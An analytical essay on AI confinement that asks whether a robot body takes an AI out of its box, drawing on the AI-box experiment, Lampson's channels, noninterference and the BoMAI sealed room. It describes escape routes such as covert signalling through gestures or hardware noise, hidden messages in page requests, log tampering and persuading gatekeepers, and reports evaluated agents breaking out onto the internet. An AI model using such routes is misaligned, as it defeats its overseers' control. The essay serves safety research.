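# Does a robot body take an AI out of its box? Embodiment and the definition of AI confinement

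## What boxing an AI means, and why an android is a hard case

AI boxing, also called AI confinement, means running an artificial intelligence so that it can affect the outside world only in ways its keepers allow. The standard picture is a computer in a locked room with no network connection and a single screen, on which one person reads what the AI has written. The reference entry on LessWrong, a web forum that has long debated boxing, similarly defines it as isolating a powerful AI from the world except for limited communication with a human liaison. According to the entry, it is difficult both to stop the AI from interacting with the world and to resist its attempts to talk its keepers into letting it out.

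Both difficulties presuppose a known boundary between the inside and outside of the box. For a computer in a locked room, the exact boundary hardly matters, because any sensible definition puts the computer inside. An android, meaning here a robot with a roughly human shape and a general AI in control of it, is a harder case because it can act on the physical world with its hands and legs, yet can also be locked in a room like a prisoner. Whether it is boxed depends on whether "boxed" means that the information going in and out is controlled, that the AI is in a closed place, or that what the AI can bring about is limited. Writers on the subject use all three meanings, which give different answers for the same android.

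### Why anyone would box an AI

Developers who don't know what a new and very capable AI is aiming at would naturally test it, but *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) explains why testing may not be safe. Its example is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of task, that plays *Super Mario Brothers* with a high score as its only objective. The AGI begins by running and jumping, but a thorough player would also find the game's bugs. Human players have already used such bugs to make the console execute code of their choosing, which lets them set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in the game's score field. If the software that passes the score to the AGI stores it in a wider format, the AGI could get an even higher score by breaking out of the simulated console and running code on the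 computer underneath. From there it might discover the internet, and with it other games of Mario that have low scores.

Nobody gave this AGI a hostile aim, but Babcock and colleagues list subgoals that many different aims would share: to continue existing, pass the test (even a test for a property that the AGI lacks), take control of the test environment, influence whatever lies outside it, and find the security holes that would make these things possible. Since testing is also the main way to study an AGI's intelligence and motives, they conclude that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". The worry no longer rests on thought experiments, because in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber-security evaluation got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems,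 published an investigation of the episode in August.

A box is meant to keep the damage from spreading when a test goes wrong. It is also meant to let developers trust what they observe. Babcock and colleagues count this as part of containment, since developers learn nothing from a test if the AGI can edit the log files they read afterwards.

Being able to switch the computer off does not remove the need for containment, because an AGI that understands its situation can look for ways around the switch. Something has to keep the switch working, and that is what Babcock and colleagues mean by containment. One could also object that boxing is either unnecessary or impractical: a flimsy box is enough for an AI that does not try to get out, and a box tight enough to hold one that does try will leave it nearly useless. The second half of this objection has some force. An AI that can only pick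 among a few multiple-choice answers will not talk its way out, but people could do and learn much less with it. The first half only helps someone who already knows whether the AI will try to get out, and people run the tests because they do not know.

### The parts of a boxed system

A model is a trained program that turns an input (a question, a camera image) into an output (a sentence, a motor command). Its weights are the numbers set during training, often many billions of them, stored in files. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run a copy. Confining an AI therefore differs from confining a person, because someone can take a copy out on a disk while the original stays where it is.

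A sensor, such as a camera or microphone, brings in information. An actuator, such as a loudspeaker or the motor in a robot's elbow, acts on the world. For the purposes of confinement, a body is a set of sensors and actuators under the AI's control.

A channel is any route by which events inside the box can affect the world outside, or the reverse. A network cable is a channel, and so is a person who reads the screen and later talks about it. Some channels are unintended. Babcock and colleagues point out that an AGI could signal to outside observers by adjusting details of its computation to change the radio noise from its hardware. Computer scientists have formal definitions of confinement that cover such leaks. The gatekeeper is the person who talks with a boxed AI and has the power to release it.

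### The AI-box experiment

The gatekeeper is also one of the two roles in a game that shaped many people's intuitions about boxing. Around 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who proposed to keep a dangerous AI in sealed hardware, where it could affect the outside world only through a single communications channel to its programmers. He replied that an AI much smarter than a human would need only a text terminal to make its keepers want to let it out. His opponents could not imagine any words that would make them want to do so, so he offered to play the AI himself.

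The two players type to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to stay engaged for that time but may resist in any way, including by dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced. The AI player may not offer or threaten anything in the real world, but he has a lot of freedom inside the fiction. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say he has supplied one and decide what any test of it shows, though the gatekeeper is free not to care. If the AI is still in the box at the end, the AI player pays a small sum ($10 in the first game and $20 in the second).

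Yudkowsky played the AI in both of those games, in March and July 2002, and both gatekeepers released him. He later played three more for larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. LessWrong also records 26 games by Justin Corwin, who was released in many but not all of them. Corwin set no time limit and approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. Other people have played since. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game that the AI player won.

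Outsiders cannot check how the winners succeeded. The protocol lets players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more, and the text of Yudkowsky's games remains unpublished. Yudkowsky kept it private because people who read the log of a lost game could decide that they would have held firm, and so learn nothing. This secrecy makes the results hard to weigh, and Yudkowsky himself calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence".

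*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* makes a good sceptical comparison with prison. If Yudkowsky can talk his way out of an imaginary box about half the time, he should have a fair chance of persuading a prison guard to release him within a few hours. Hardly anyone would expect that to work, because real guards have something to lose. On the other hand, a real gatekeeper would have to hold out for years against something cleverer than any human player, and might have real reasons to say yes, such as a cure that works, as well as real reasons to refuse. It seems fair to conclude that some people who could not imagine giving in did give in, and that the scores are not a sound basis for estimating how likely a real gatekeeper is to do so. Babcock and colleagues conclude from the games only that developers should not let an untrusted AGI hold two-way conversations once it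 passes some level of intelligence.

### What counts as getting out

One rule of the game matters more than the scores for the meaning of "box". The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper "really, voluntarily" lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count. Nor does the AI player win if the gatekeeper does something that, Yudkowsky writes, a real AI could obviously use to get loose. His two examples are accepting a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device (a machine that builds things at the scale of molecules) and granting the AI "input-only" internet access over a link that can send arbitrary HTTP GET commands. A browser sends a GET command to request a web page, and whoever chooses the address can hide a message in it, so the AI could also send information out.

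This makes sense because the game was meant to test whether an AI could take over a human mind by talking. A blueprint with a hidden purpose would instead test how well the gatekeeper reads blueprints. For the same reason, the rules give the gatekeeper both the sole power to free the AI and the right to do so, and leave out cases where the AI escapes by persuading someone else, such as a night janitor with a phone.

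But the result is an odd notion of a box. Although the argument starts with sealed hardware that has one channel, the win condition depends only on whether the gatekeeper has decided to release the AI. If the gatekeeper builds the device from the blueprint and the device overruns the laboratory, the AI is still in the box under the rules, so long as nobody agreed to release it. The same reasoning extends to bodies, although Yudkowsky does not discuss them. A gatekeeper could connect the AI to a robot for an experiment, maintain that this was not a release, and remain undefeated. The AI player could not appeal, because the protocol lets the gatekeeper settle any dispute about the rules.

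Yudkowsky saw this gap, and one of the variants he suggests lets the AI also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a Trojan Horse gift. This counts as an escape even if the gatekeeper never decides to let the AI out, which the original rules require. A third person reads the chat to judge whether it happened, because the gatekeeper may have no idea what he has accepted.

Michael Cohen objects that the AI in the game is in a sense not really boxed, because an information channel runs from it straight to the outside world. On that view, the hardware was not fully sealed even before anyone typed. He made the remark in the discussion around *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), his proposal for an AI that works in a sealed room with its human operator.

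### An android behind a locked door

Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) is a familiar example of a confined android. Ava, an intelligent humanoid robot, lives in a locked apartment in the isolated house of her maker, Nathan. Caleb, a programmer, comes for a week to talk with her and judge whether she really thinks. He grows attached to her and secretly changes the security system so that the doors open instead of locking during power cuts, which Ava can cause. She leaves her rooms, kills Nathan, takes his key card and departs in the helicopter meant for Caleb. Experiments on how people respond to robots bear on how likely a person in Caleb's position is to grow attached.

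Ava has a body both before and after she escapes, so having one does not distinguish a captive android from an escaped one. It is less clear when she gets out. She is already switching off the power, and with it Nathan's cameras, while she is in her apartment. Caleb then decides to free her, and she walks through a door only later. Caleb is not a gatekeeper in the game's sense, because he is physically able to free her but has no right to. Yudkowsky lists that combination among the variants for others to try.

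People also disagree about whether a body confines an AI or frees it. *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, an essay on LessWrong, treats a body as a restraint because physical law limits what it can do. It argues that an AI running on a phone or a factory robot is tied to that machine, while an AI spread over a network has no single point from which anyone could control it. *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, a post on a personal blog, argues against giving AI a robot body because a superintelligent AI able to move about the world would be out of "the box" and could replicate in ways nobody could stop. Both are opinion pieces that offer little evidence. The first has in mind an AI that lives inside one piece of hardware and the second an AI that can walk away, but one android can fit both descriptions.

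### Four cases

It helps to fix the details. Later sections test each definition of the box on the following four cases.

In Case A the model runs on computers inside the android, so the weights are wherever the android is. The android has no radio or other network link, and its keepers hold it in a locked room.

In Case B the model runs in a data centre and controls the android by radio. The android sends camera images to the model, and the model sends back motor commands. If somebody destroyed the android, the model would lose the use of its cameras and hands but keep running.

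In Case C, the android from Case A still has its model on board and no radio, but the door is open and it may walk anywhere and meet anyone.

In Case D, the AI controls only a simulated body in a simulated world, and the whole simulation runs on an isolated computer.

Cases A and D show that having a body and being confined are separate properties. The keepers have confined both AIs in the everyday sense of the word, but only the AI in Case A has a body. Either property can also change without the other. If the keepers in Case A removed the android's limbs and cameras and left its computer running in the same locked room, the AI would lose its body but be no freer than before. If someone ran a cable from the computer in Case D to the internet, the AI would be out of its box by almost anyone's definition, even though it still had no body.

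Someone may object that the AI in Case D does have a body, though not a physical one. *Glamour muscles* (2023) goes further and denies that embodiment consists in owning a body or moving it through space. It treats embodiment as a continuing negotiation over the body's function, design and integrity. On this view, a program unable to move through physical space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. A reader who accepts this could say that the AI in Case D is embodied and the android in Case A is not. That would not change the lock on the door or what each AI can reach. The android in Case A can hit a visitor or try the door handle, while the simulated hands in Case D touch nothing outside the computer.

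## The box as a set of controlled information channels

One way to define a box is by the information that can get in and out of it, regardless of its physical form. By this definition, a steel vault with an outside telephone line is a poor box, while a computer on an ordinary desk is a good one if its keepers control every information channel. An android can also be a good box if its keepers control all of its channels.

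The case for this definition is that the escapes people worry about most are transfers of information. An AI could send its weights to a computer abroad, or use language to persuade a guard to help it. Physical precautions do little to prevent either. The editorial introduction to Yampolskiy's essay *The AI containment problem* quotes Elon Musk on his plan to build Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, so that people "can run away from it and most likely overpower it". That would help someone the robot was chasing, but it would not stop the robot from sending out a copy of its model over a wireless connection.

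### Lampson's confined program

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) considered a customer who has to give confidential data to someone else's program. A firm that uses such a program for its payroll, for example, has to give it the salaries but wants to be sure that the program cannot pass them to its owner. If the program gets the sums wrong, the firm can see the mistake and complain, but a leak usually leaves no trace. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he sorted the routes a leak could take into three kinds.

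Storage channels are places the program can write to and an outsider can read, then or later, such as a shared file. Legitimate channels are ones the program is supposed to use but can hide extra information in. Lampson's example is the bill, because the owner must receive a copy and the exact amount can encode a few bits. Covert channels are ones nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. An outsider may detect that effect only faintly and with noise, but Lampson points out that a suitable code can still send a message reliably, if slowly, unless the effect is exactly zero.

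An android has all three kinds of channel. It could scratch a mark on the wall for a cleaner to find the next day (storage), hide a second meaning in its spoken answers (legitimate), or use the pattern of its footsteps to signal to a person on the floor below (covert).

Lampson requires that any program a confined program calls be either trusted or confined too. He rejects the simpler rule of forbidding all calls to other programs as impractical, since a program can hardly do anything without calling the operating system. The customer, not the program, must determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system must enforce this, for instance by slowing the program down. The program must also keep no memory from one call to the next. If this takes too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on how much information the covert channels can carry. Half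 a century later, the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists Lampson's rules as the minimum for confining an AI, and adds that confinement means controlling information as well as restricting the system physically.

The rules would severely restrict an android. Its keepers would have to wipe its memory between visits. They would have to either trust each visitor or confine the visitor too, roughly as Cohen does by sealing the operator in the room with the AI. They would also have to decide how the android moves wherever an outsider might see it, so the AI could make little use of its body.

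Lampson writes that confinement is a constraint someone can impose on a program while it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. The same android can therefore be confined at one time and free at another, so nobody can tell whether it is boxed by inspecting the android alone. Lampson also doubts that there is any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and an android in a room with people is much more complex than that.

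### An authority that permits exchanges

Roman Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied Lampson's problem to AI. His AI confinement problem is to restrict an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the confinement authority has authorised the exchange. This covers any information passing in either direction between the AI and anyone outside, whereas Lampson wanted only to keep one customer's data from one owner.

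The clause about authorisation allows an AI to be confined while people use it. It also gives a better result than the AI-box game in one of the cases that Yudkowsky had to exclude explicitly. A gatekeeper who grants "input-only" internet access has not authorised outgoing messages, so an AI that hides messages in its page requests has broken confinement, whether or not anyone agreed to release it. The blueprint with a hidden purpose is a harder case, because the authority approved the document without understanding it. Read literally, the definition seems to count that AI as still confined.

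Yampolskiy's wording is also unclear when applied to a body. If the authority permits an android to walk around a laboratory, it has presumably permitted people there to see it walk, but perhaps not to receive messages encoded in how it walks. An authority that wanted to control such messages would have to say so in advance and have some way to check for them.

Pittman and Soboleski (2018), in *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment*, go further and hold that containment can exist only in the "cyber world", meaning a digitised environment. On that view, a lock on an ordinary door could not contain an android. But they built their ontology from keywords and their frequencies in the existing literature, most of which concerns software. The ontology is therefore evidence of how writers have used the word "containment", but only a weak reason to think that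 walls do not count as containment.

### Six requirements for a container

Babcock and colleagues give a more practical list of six things that a layer of software around an AGI under test should do. The right-hand column below describes what each would involve if the AGI had a body.

| Requirement | For a computer | For an android |
|---|---|---|
| No unintended channels | Block internet access, radio interference and deleted files left on a disk | Also account for whatever people can see, hear or feel the body do, and whatever its cameras and microphones pick up |
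| Trustworthy logs | Stop the AI from editing log files or what a debugger shows | Put the recorders where its hands cannot reach them |
| Reliable checks | Install tripwires that shut the AI down, and that it can neither remove nor study in detail | Protect the stop circuit from its hands, and find a way to stop it that does not drop a heavy machine on someone |
| Reproducibility | Get the same result again from the same inputs and the same random seed | Record all the sensor data for replay, and accept that friction, wear and people will differ next time |
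| Secure reset | Return the hardware to a pristine state after each test | Do so for every motor controller, and for the room and anything the android moved or marked |
| Test isolation | Stop separate experiments from signalling to each other | Keep androids out of each other's sight and hearing, and clear away what one might leave for the next |

Reproducibility may be the hardest of these to achieve. Engineers can feed a recorded camera stream back into the model and check that it makes the same decisions. But if they change the model slightly and it turns its head left where it had turned right, the replay cannot continue, because the recording does not show what was on the left. Reset is also incomplete, because keepers can repaint a room but cannot erase a visitor's memory of a conversation.

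These difficulties all arise because a body exists to change its surroundings, whereas Babcock and colleagues want developers to be able to interpret the AGI's operation as a series of pure, deterministic function calls. A pure function takes an input, returns an output and changes nothing else, and the six requirements guard against departures from that model. In Case D, the simulated body can be part of the function because the simulated world is data on the same computer, but in Case A, each step the android takes is a departure.

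The list also shows that lacking a radio does little to confine an android. Without one, it has an air gap, a physical separation from any network, which Babcock and colleagues consider insufficient even for a computer. An air gap reduces the number of channels but does not protect the test data or the hardware from the AI.

### Noninterference

Lampson's rules and the six requirements describe what to build. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced a definition of success that does not depend on how the system is built. Under this definition, called noninterference, one party does not interfere with another if the second observes the same things whatever the first does. *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, explains this by comparing a history in which everybody acts with one from which all of the first party's actions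 have been deleted. If the second party can tell the two histories apart, the first has interfered.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the condition as

test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a)

Here α is any sequence of actions by any of the parties, and *a* is one further action, by which the party dom(a) observes the system. The function purge deletes from α all actions by parties that must not interfere with dom(a), and test gives what dom(a) sees on performing *a* after a given sequence. The system is secure if the two sides are equal for every α and *a*.

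Suppose an android is in a locked room and a guard is in the corridor. In the action sequence α, the android raises its arm and the guard switches on the corridor light. Purging α for the guard leaves only his own action, switching on the light. If he checks whether the light is on, he gets the same answer in both histories, so the condition holds for that observation. If he looks through the window in the door, he sees a raised arm in the full history and a lowered arm in the purged one, so the android has interfered with him. Bricking up the window would fix this case, but the condition must also hold for everything the guard could hear through the wall.

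The noninterference formula doesn't mention walls, cables or bodies, so it applies the same test to an android as to a computer in a vault. This is the best argument for defining the box by its channels. Rushby complains that older definitions, which listed who may access what, were tied to particular mechanisms. He says they gave no guidance where those mechanisms fell short, and that plainly insecure systems could technically satisfy them. Someone who checks an android against a list of forbidden parts, such as radios and network cards, could likewise approve an insecure one.

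For a computer, engineers can sometimes prove that the test holds. They cannot try every sequence of actions, but a result called the unwinding theorem lets them check single steps instead. They group together the states that look alike to the observer and then establish that

- states that look alike give the observer the same outputs,
- they still look alike after the same action, and
- an action by the forbidden party never changes how things look to the observer.

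Together, those conditions guarantee noninterference for sequences of any length. But the theorem applies to a machine with defined states, actions and outputs. According to slides from Purdue University, the definition may be difficult to apply to real systems, and the systems in the slides are computers with files. Nobody has listed the states of a room with an android in it, or everything a person outside might notice.

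Even where strict noninterference can be proved, it is too demanding for a useful AI, because answering a question is itself interference. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote that a system that leaks no information at all from a simulated world into ours is "impossible, or at least pointless". Blocking incoming information raises a similar problem. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues, again following Chalmers, that completely imprisoning a machine in a virtual world would mean withholding every fact about the real world from it, so it could not help with any real problem.

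Rushby's own subject, channel control, offers a way round this. A channel-control policy permits information to flow from one party to another only through a named mediator. In one of his examples, a Top Secret part of a system may send information to a Confidential part only through a trusted "downgrader". Yampolskiy's authority could take the downgrader's place, though Rushby was not writing about AI. The AI would then be permitted to affect the world only through the authority. This is a precise version of the ordinary picture of a box with a gatekeeper, and it has the same weakness. Rushby notes that specifying what the mediators must do is a separate problem, so a gatekeeper could pass on a disastrous message without breaking the policy.

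### Counting bits

If some information has to get through, keepers can try to limit the amount. The usual unit is the bit, which is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. A sender who can choose among N different messages can convey at most log₂ N bits.

An AI limited to answering twenty yes/no questions can send at most 20 bits, enough to pick one of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible sets of answers. This assumes that it cannot also signal through the timing of its answers. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) classes a small number of yes/no questions as "heavy" containment, the most secure and most costly kind, and follows Yampolskiy in having the answers securely shuffled before anyone reads them.

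A 1,000-character message from the AI in ordinary English carries about 1,000 bits, at a rough figure of one bit per character. The figure is low because English is repetitive and a reader can guess many of the letters. If the AI could use 26 letters and a space in any order, the limit would be about 4,750 bits.

An android can send far more. Give it 30 joints, let the AI command each one 50 times a second, and let each command have 10 bits of precision:

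30 × 50 × 10 = 15,000 bits per second

Each round of commands lasts one fiftieth of a second and contains up to 300 bits, which is fifteen times the allowance for the twenty questions. One second of movement could in principle carry as much information as fifteen of the written messages.

These figures are illustrative upper bounds, not measurements. Motors respond slowly, neighbouring elbow positions look alike, and a person watching the android would take in only a tiny part of the information in the commands. Keepers who wanted a guarantee would still have to start from the upper bound and then show how much information the body and the watchers lose.

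The count is useful for some questions. A message that changes a gatekeeper's mind probably needs more than 20 bits, and Babcock and colleagues describe the aim of heavy containment as stopping an AGI from sending messages complex enough for manipulation. The count can also be reassuring. A model with 100 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 800 billion bits. An android gesturing at 15,000 bits a second would need about 20 months to convey them, even if it never paused and every gesture was legible.

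Keepers can also limit the information that reaches the AI, which is sometimes called input boxing. The method relies on the idea that an agent needs a certain amount of information about its surroundings to bring about a given result. If what it started with plus what it has gathered falls short of that amount, it cannot succeed, however clever it is. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd showed in a related theorem that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the disorder of that system by at most one bit more than it could have without any information about the system's state. But a single short password can open a large store of further information, so the limit is only useful if the keepers also control whatever the AI could learn next. Input boxing suits an android poorly, because one modest camera (640 by 480 pixels, 24 bits per pixel, 30 frames a second) produces about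 221 million bits a second before compression, and a model trained on human writing already knows a lot about doors and guards. The method suits Case D better, since the keepers decide what the simulated world contains.

### Small messages with large effects

The obvious objection to these calculations is that bits do not measure consequences. One bit can open an electric lock, and a push that sends a guard down a flight of stairs carries very little information. A thousand-character poem carries far more and may have no effect.

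A defender of the channel definition can reply that the lock and the push are channels too. Pushing a guard down the stairs changes what the guard sees, so it violates noninterference just as a whispered message would. This reply is correct if the list of outside observations is complete. If the android cracks a pipe that no observer on the list ever looks at, noninterference still holds despite the damage.

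However, the reply only covers a completely closed channel. Once the keepers permit some exchange, they need to know how much harm it could do, and they may not be able to judge that from a limit in bits. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) revisits Lampson's customer, but supposes that the program and its owner can both reason. Unlike an ordinary program, which doesn't select what it leaks by importance, a reasoning one can work out which single fact would harm the customer most, such as whether she has a certain diagnosis. If the owner can work out the same thing, the two don't have to agree in advance what the message will be about, and the program can send the answer in one bit.

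He concludes that a limit on leakage supports a limit on harm only if at least one of three things is also true:

- the sender is not strategic,
- the two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact, or
- the capacity that remains is smaller than the information in the most damaging fact available.

The first condition is usually what the keepers of a boxed AI are trying to find out. The second is hard to believe of a model trained on human writing, because it shares much background with everyone outside the box. If the damaging fact is an evenly balanced yes or no, the third condition requires a limit of less than one bit. If the harm would require a long record, an ordinary capacity limit can still meet the third condition, so counting bits is still somewhat useful.

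Schroeder de Witt writes about leaked secrets and does not consider robots. A body seems to make the problem worse, because a push can do harm without an accomplice to interpret it. A command to swing an arm at shoulder height has the same number of bits wherever people are standing and however strong the motor is, but the harm depends on both. Researchers who study leakage can partly address this by weighting information by how useful it would be to an adversary. To apply that to an android, someone would first have to specify which of its possible movements are harmful and how harmful they are. The keepers would then be specifying permitted effects, and the number of bits would be secondary.

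Noninterference is a sensible test of whether anything gets out of an android's box at all. Capacity in bits is a reasonable measure for text but a poor one for limbs.

### The four cases

In Case A, the android is boxed if its keepers control what people outside the room can see and hear of it, what visitors learn from it, and what it leaves behind. If the room has a window on a public street, the android is not boxed even with the door locked, because it can sign to passers-by.

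Case B is not boxed as it stands, because nobody has been assigned to control the camera images, the motor commands or who meets the android. Its advantage over Case A is that all the commands to the body pass through one radio link, where the keepers could put a mediator of the kind Rushby describes to inspect, delay or refuse them. In Case A the commands run through wiring inside the android, so a mediator would also have to be inside, within the android's reach.

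The AI in Case C is out of the box because it can speak to anyone it meets and hand them things. It has no radio, so a keeper who counted only cables and antennas as channels might call it isolated.

Case D is the easiest to box. The simulated body's movements convey nothing to the outside while they stay in the computer's memory, so the keepers can concentrate on the screen, the log files and stray emissions from the hardware. But if a researcher watches the body on a monitor, its hands can spell out words to her as well as physical hands could, and the limit of 15,000 bits a second applies to them too.

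## The box as a closed place that can hold a body and people

Keepers can also define a box by location. They draw a boundary around a place, and every person and machine within it, which could include an android, counts as inside while the door is shut. If the AI talks to someone in the same room, nothing has leaked, because that person is in the box too.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out a careful version of this idea, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). It addresses a problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose whatever actions bring it the most reward, a number its trainers supply. A capable enough program could get more reward by seizing control of the supply than by doing its task, and it would then have a reason to get rid of anyone who might take it back. Cohen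 and his colleagues wanted BoMAI to have nothing to gain from power over the outside world.

### How the sealed room works

A human operator enters a room with the computer that runs BoMAI, and the door locks. At each step BoMAI displays text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. He is there to judge things that no program can score, such as whether an argument is good. Cohen and colleagues do not count his presence as a safety measure.

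Each episode has a fixed number of steps and a time limit. If the operator presses the button to leave early, the computer completes the episode by entering a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and then the door opens. The door locks again when an operator returns and starts the next episode.

"Myopic" describes what the AI maximises. In each episode it picks its actions to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

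r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ

Here rⱼ is the reward at step j and m is the number of steps in the episode. The sum excludes rewards from later episodes. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a reward of at most 1, and after 60 steps BoMAI persuades the operator to leave and build it a factory. It has earned at most 60, it gets no reward for the other 40 steps, and nothing the factory does later can raise the total. If it had kept the operator in the room and pleased him, it could have earned up to 100.

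Cohen and colleagues draw the set-up as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. During an episode, arrows lead from each action to the state of the room. From there, they lead to the text and reward that BoMAI receives and to the room's state at the next step. Arrows connect the room with the outside world only between episodes, when the operator can walk in or out. An action can therefore affect the outside world, and through it the rewards of later episodes, but no path leads from an action to the outside world and back to a reward in the same episode. A clever enough BoMAI would work out that an outside world exists, but could not use it to increase its reward in the current episode.

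All of this depends on the builders closing every channel for the whole episode, a requirement as strict as any in the channel definition. If BoMAI could get a message out while the door was shut, it might recruit someone to interfere with its rewards before the episode ended. With the channels closed, a person can be inside and talk freely with the AI.

### What the theorem proves

The diagram shows how rewards really arise, but BoMAI has to learn this from experience, and it could learn something slightly different. The computer stores each reward in its memory, so BoMAI could model the reward either as the number the operator types or as the number the memory ends up holding. Both models make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the memory. If BoMAI planned with the memory model, the outside world would matter to it, and it might try to trick the operator into starting some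 process, once he had left, that would change the stored number.

To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour models that need little memory. Each candidate model is a program that predicts observations and rewards from actions. It can use only ℓ cells of working memory during an episode, but has no memory limit between episodes. Its starting weight (the probability BoMAI assigns it before seeing any data) is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = ½, a program that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

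A program in which the operator's typing fixes the reward only has to model the room during an episode, and can wait until afterwards to update its model of the outside world. A program in which the reward depends on what the operator does after he leaves has to compute his actions before it can output the reward, so it should need extra memory to represent the outside world.

The "should" in that sentence is the space-requirements assumption. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards in it do not depend on any outside event that the current episode's actions caused. They assume that, among models that predict accurately enough, every model that is not benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. From this they prove a theorem that they call eventual benignity:

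lim (β → 0) P[from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model] = 1

BoMAI plans with whichever model it currently finds most probable, and the proof uses a standard result guaranteeing that this model eventually predicts accurately. Making β small gives the models that need more memory than the true one a tiny combined starting weight. If that weight is less than 1/1,000 of the true model's, the chance that it keeps overtaking the true model's weight forever is below 1 in 1,000. So with high probability BoMAI eventually settles on accurate models that need no more memory than the true one, and by the assumption these are all benign.

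This result holds only in the long run. It doesn't specify the episode at which BoMAI becomes safe or a value of β small enough for a real room. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument that BoMAI would learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That is plausible, but the dangerous period for a new AI may well be the one the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Nobody could run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

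The evidence for the space-requirements assumption is thin, as Cohen and colleagues admit. For each of ten simulated control tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the entries with above-average results. Larger tasks mostly needed wider networks. A pendulum with 3 numbers in its state needed 8 units, and a two-legged walker with 24 needed 1,600. But an easier walker, also with 24 numbers, needed only 400. The assumption compares modelling a room with modelling the same room plus its surroundings, and none of the ten tasks tests that.

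Even a benign BoMAI may not be honest, because it earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this fault by trial and error, for example by sending in a better-informed team to ask for the best case against the last proposal.

### The glass room and its critic

Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that might meet these requirements. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in order, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box inside a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves). The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware. He types by blocking laser beams with his hand, and blocking one particular beam ends the episode and lets him out. If air leaks into either vacuum during an episode, pressure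 sensors erase the computer's memory and set off explosives that destroy the installation and kill the operator. Cohen and colleagues think that a nation or a large company could afford the room, and that the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's.

They then argue that the operator could send no more than some chosen number of bits through the walls. Vibration is the main worry, because something solid has to hold up the glass box. But a person can produce only a limited amount of energy in an episode, so engineers could damp the support and mask any remaining vibration with random noise. The argument assumes that information travels only by matter, vibrations in matter, light or gravitational waves, and that nobody can start a nuclear reaction with their body and clothes.

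When Cohen described this room in an online discussion, a critic said he still would not trust it to hold a superintelligent AI. The critic argued that such an AI might understand physics better than its keepers, and that a proof that escape is impossible holds only if the keepers' physics is correct. Cohen agreed that the proof depends on physical assumptions, but replied that one can still estimate how likely they are to be true. He finds them extremely likely for a person or a computer with a limited supply of energy.

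The critic also argued that the box need not be secure if the AI does not want to get out, and that the AI need not be safe if it cannot get out. He thought BoMAI would not want to get out as long as manipulating the operator was easier than breaking through the walls. This is a fair point about how strong the walls have to be, but they are still necessary. BoMAI has no use for the outside world only because the walls prevent anything it does there from affecting its reward before the episode ends. If the room had a telephone, the same AI with the same objective might have a good reason to call someone.

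The exchange also shows that whether an AI counts as boxed depends on where the boundary runs. Cohen had remarked that the AI in the AI-box game is not really boxed, and the critic took him to mean BoMAI. Cohen replied that he meant an AI that prints to a screen in the outside world, and that he considers BoMAI "truly boxed". Both AIs print text for a person to read, but the gatekeeper in the game can act on it in the outside world immediately, while BoMAI's operator has to end the episode first.

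### An android in the glass room

The keepers could put an android in the glass box with the operator. BoMAI's actions would then be motor commands instead of printed text, and its observations would include camera images. Cohen and colleagues assume that the glass box contains only a person in clothes and do not discuss this case, so what follows extends their argument.

The short horizon still applies when the AI has a body. Their mathematics requires only a finite number of possible actions and observations, and motor commands and camera images of fixed precision meet that requirement. Events after the door opens still add nothing to the episode's reward. If the room stays sealed and the space-requirements assumption still holds, an android with this objective eventually has no more reason to break out than the text version had.

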